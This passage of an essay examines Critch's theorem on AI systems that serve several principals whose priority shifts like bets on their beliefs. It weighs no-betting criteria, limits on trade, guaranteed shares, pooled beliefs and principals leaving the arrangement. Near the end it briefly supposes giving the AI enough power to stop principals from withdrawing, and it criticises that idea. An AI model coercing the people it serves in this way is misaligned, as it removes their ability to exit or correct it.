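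The no-betting condition can be too easy to satisfy. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that adding a state everyone considers impossible can change whether a bet satisfies it. Suppose Alice and Bob's policy also promised each of them a whole cake if the robot saw a blue one. Neither thinks this could happen, but if both believed it would, they would both prefer the policy to an even split, so the bet would now satisfy the condition. Considering only averages of the principals' actual beliefs would prevent this. Gilboa and Samuelson add in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the condition may be too narrow for people who don't assign a single probability to each event.

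### Respecting each party's beliefs

One objection to these criteria is that nobody has the right to overrule Alice and Bob. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their approach is paternalistic. They assume a planner knows that biases such as overconfidence have distorted some people's beliefs, and they largely set aside people who started from different priors. But Critch thinks differences in genes, culture and education give people different priors, so his principals may disagree without any such bias. If the principals are nations, there may also be no planner above them to judge whose beliefs are distorted, and each would see a ban on bets as a loss.

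A more radical reply treats beliefs as part of a person's preferences, and so as no more open to criticism than a taste for apples. Gilboa and colleagues show that beliefs and tastes can look alike, using two trades that the same equations describe. In one, Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, Bob values a banana as much as two apples, and they trade fruit. In the other, Ann thinks a high oil price is twice as likely as a low one, Bill thinks the opposite, and they bet on it. Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility also derives probabilities and utilities together from a person's choices, so one can regard both as mere descriptions of those choices.

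Gilboa and colleagues call this view coherent but point out that people treat beliefs and tastes differently. We ask experts about probabilities and criticise wishful thinking, whereas no expert can tell Alice whether she likes bananas. When Ann and Bill disagree about oil, at least one of them is wrong, which isn't true of Alice and Bob's different tastes in fruit.

The difference matters for an AI's principals too. Bob accepts the bet because he wants cake and thinks the bet will get him more of it. If his probability is badly wrong, his agreement is poor evidence that the policy serves him. His agreement may still be a good reason to let him choose, especially if nobody else can be trusted to choose for him.

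### Are the bets altruistic?

Some commentators on the theorem reject the argument from consent's assumption that principals bet out of self-interest. Kelly betting suits a gambler with log utility, but a principal's utility isn't generally logarithmic in its priority. Most small changes in weight don't affect what the AI does, while a change across a threshold, such as two-thirds in the cake example, can alter its behaviour completely. A selfish principal would therefore care only about the thresholds. Since the weights follow Bayes' rule regardless, these commentators conclude that principals must be betting for the common good, to keep the policy Pareto-optimal.

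A reply in the same discussion shows that self-interest alone can explain the cake bet. Let half a cake be worth h to each principal. By their own beliefs, both gain from the bet if h is below 27. After a red cake, giving Alice all of it scores 27, as before, and splitting it scores h. The robot therefore gives her the whole cake exactly when both principals would have wanted the bet. Changes in weight that don't affect any decision harm nobody. Bob's remaining weight reflects how bad an outcome he was willing to risk in a case he considered unlikely, and isn't a prize like leftover money.

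The reply seems right as long as the starting weights give each principal more than they could get without a deal. The policy worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob is also Pareto-optimal, and Bob would need some generosity to choose it over an even split. The motive also matters after the bet, because a principal who joined out of self-interest has no altruistic reason to stay after losing.

### When limits on betting help

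Blume and colleagues ask the same question about markets and judge the results by the true probabilities. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no other way of dividing the goods would be better for one person and no worse for the others. In their model, if two people disagree about the chance of some history and neither has zero consumption throughout, an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by people's own beliefs is never Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. If everyone is equally patient, any allocation in which someone vanishes also fails to be Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities.

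However, the better division depends on the true probabilities, which a regulator may not know. Suppose Olive thinks the chance of heads is 0.6 and Piet thinks it is 0.4. They have log utility and equal wealth, and they bet on one toss. An even split would be better for both than betting only if the true chance of heads were between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Blume and colleagues therefore compare market rules by their worst case. For every combination of beliefs and true probabilities in a chosen range, they calculate each person's expected utility using the true probabilities and record the lowest. The best rule is the one whose lowest recorded utility is highest.

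In the main example, one of two people receives two-thirds of total income each period and the other receives one-third. Both have γ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.96. Each person's estimate of the chance that a particular one of them gets the larger income can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The table shows how much the worst case improves relative to unrestricted trade, expressed as a permanent rise in consumption.

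| Rule | True chance is 0.5 | True chance is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| People can trade only a bond | 6.4% | 22.1% |
| Nobody can owe more than two years' average income | 2.7% | 20.0% |
| A tax on trades, with a loose borrowing limit | 2.9% | 13.9% |

A borrowing limit caps how much anyone can lose, while a tax only slows the losses and makes it harder to recover from them. The best borrowing limit is 36% of average annual income. People who agreed on the probabilities would borrow about 33% to even out their incomes, so this limit still lets people insure themselves but stops most of the betting.

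These results don't show that limits on trade usually help. The criterion is based only on the worst case, so it doesn't account for how rare large disagreements might be. Unrestricted trade is better if everyone's belief lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Blume and colleagues also looked for rules that benefit both people, judged by the true probabilities. For more than half of the combinations of beliefs, switching to bonds helped one person and hurt the other. They consider their most important limitation to be that the model leaves out incentive effects, so restrictions never reduce the total available. An AI that protects principals from their errors might also give them less reason to improve their models.

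### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a guaranteed minimum. Suppose an AI divides a resource between two principals who have log utility and equal starting weights, and each is 90% sure of a different result. If they bet fully on their beliefs, the winner gets 90% and the loser 10%, and beforehand each values this bet as much as receiving 72% for certain. If the AI guarantees everyone at least 20%, each values the policy at 70%, compared with 50% for an even split. The guarantee doubles what the loser gets, and beforehand it seems a small sacrifice to both because each thinks they are unlikely to need it. Over a long series of bets it would seem a larger one, because each would expect to end up with nearly everything and the guarantee would cap them at 80%.

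Guaranteeing a principal a share of the resource is better than guaranteeing a minimum priority weight. In the cake example, a minimum weight below one-third would have no effect, and one above it would make the robot split every cake. A weight also depends on the scale of the principal's utility, so a minimum of 10% means little by itself. Making the weights respond less to each observation would, like the tax on trades, slow the losses without limiting them.

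A second remedy is to give the AI one pooled belief and fixed weights on the principals' utilities. The AI could still learn from experience which principals forecast better, but they would not gain a larger share for it. Alice and Bob would lose the chance to bet, which each expects to gain from. Principals might also exaggerate their forecasts to influence the AI's actions.

The pooled probability can itself be wrong, as Mongin shows with an urn of mostly black balls and some white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and both people draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives a probability of 10%, and the average is also 10%. But the observer can infer from their answers that both drew white, so the number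 is certainly even.

Pivato and Tchouante make a related objection, that the 2004 condition that leads to averaging can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses the further problem of how a planner should choose a model while suspecting that the individuals' beliefs are misspecified.

A narrower rule would forbid bets on facts that make no difference to the decision. The AI could still use the colour of the cake as evidence about something that matters, such as whether the cake is safe to eat, but not to decide who deserves it. Blume and colleagues give some support for this, since an allocation is Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities only if nobody's consumption depends on events that leave everyone's income unchanged. The rule would stop principals from gaining priority through a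 better model of camera noise. But it wouldn't cover the farm, where the harvest shows who was right and also determines how much there is to share.

A designer could use the no-betting test to enforce such a rule. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a regulator might ask the parties to a large financial deal to present a single belief under which none of them loses. The regulator would need to know their utilities but not their actual beliefs, so nobody would gain by misreporting a belief. The designer could ask the same of an AI's principals, after fixing the list of possible states so that nobody could add another, such as a blue cake.

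Critch would prefer that principals share information first. He told Filan that an AI should leave people's preferences as they are, but that people can correct each other's beliefs. In his experience, a long enough conversation about a persistent disagreement always uncovers some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. If so, many bets on priority would rest on misunderstandings. He can imagine a future in which people have a right to informed trade, as they now have a right to education.

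But principals may not want to share what they know. If Alice has already seen that the cake is red, she gets all of it by keeping quiet and perhaps only half by telling Bob. Even if neither has seen it, both would refuse to look before agreeing on a policy, because they could no longer bet on the colour afterwards. Somebody would therefore have to make sharing a condition of the deal, or offer a larger starting weight in exchange. Filan also pointed out that explaining everything relevant could take a lot of effort, and that some knowledge is hard to put into words. If people start from different priors, some disagreement would remain even after sharing.

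### A losing principal who wants to leave

Critch's theorem assumes that principals can't withdraw. If they can, the AI can only carry out bets that leave the loser with at least as much as they could get by leaving. Suppose either of the two principals with log utility could leave at any time and secure 20% of the resource alone. If a policy left the loser with 10%, the loser would leave as soon as the result was known. The AI could still carry out a smaller bet that left the loser with 20%, and each principal would value it at 70% of the resource, the same as with the guaranteed minimum.

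The value of leaving can also change. A country that has no good alternative when it signs might learn over ten years how to build its own AI. It would then need a larger share to stay in the agreement, possibly just as its priority was falling.

As in the experiment on ice, a principal with a poor model may stay hopeful for too long. In one simulation by Blume and colleagues, a trader who believes that a 50% chance is 55% loses wealth on average for 50 periods. Given his beliefs, he attributes the losses to bad luck and still expects to prosper. A principal like him might leave only when he had little left to lose.

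One could prevent principals from leaving, by law or by giving the AI enough power to stop them. That would preserve the bets, but it would hold people permanently to choices they made on false beliefs, which is the outcome Critch fears. He also notes that people change their beliefs just by thinking longer, and his model of the principals doesn't allow for this. A principal who realized their mistake this way could not recover the priority they had already lost because of it.

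If principals can leave and build a rival AI, the race that Critch hoped to prevent could begin later, with more powerful systems. A guaranteed share large enough to keep every principal in the agreement would reduce that risk. But it would also make the bets smaller, so the policy would look less attractive to each principal when they sign.
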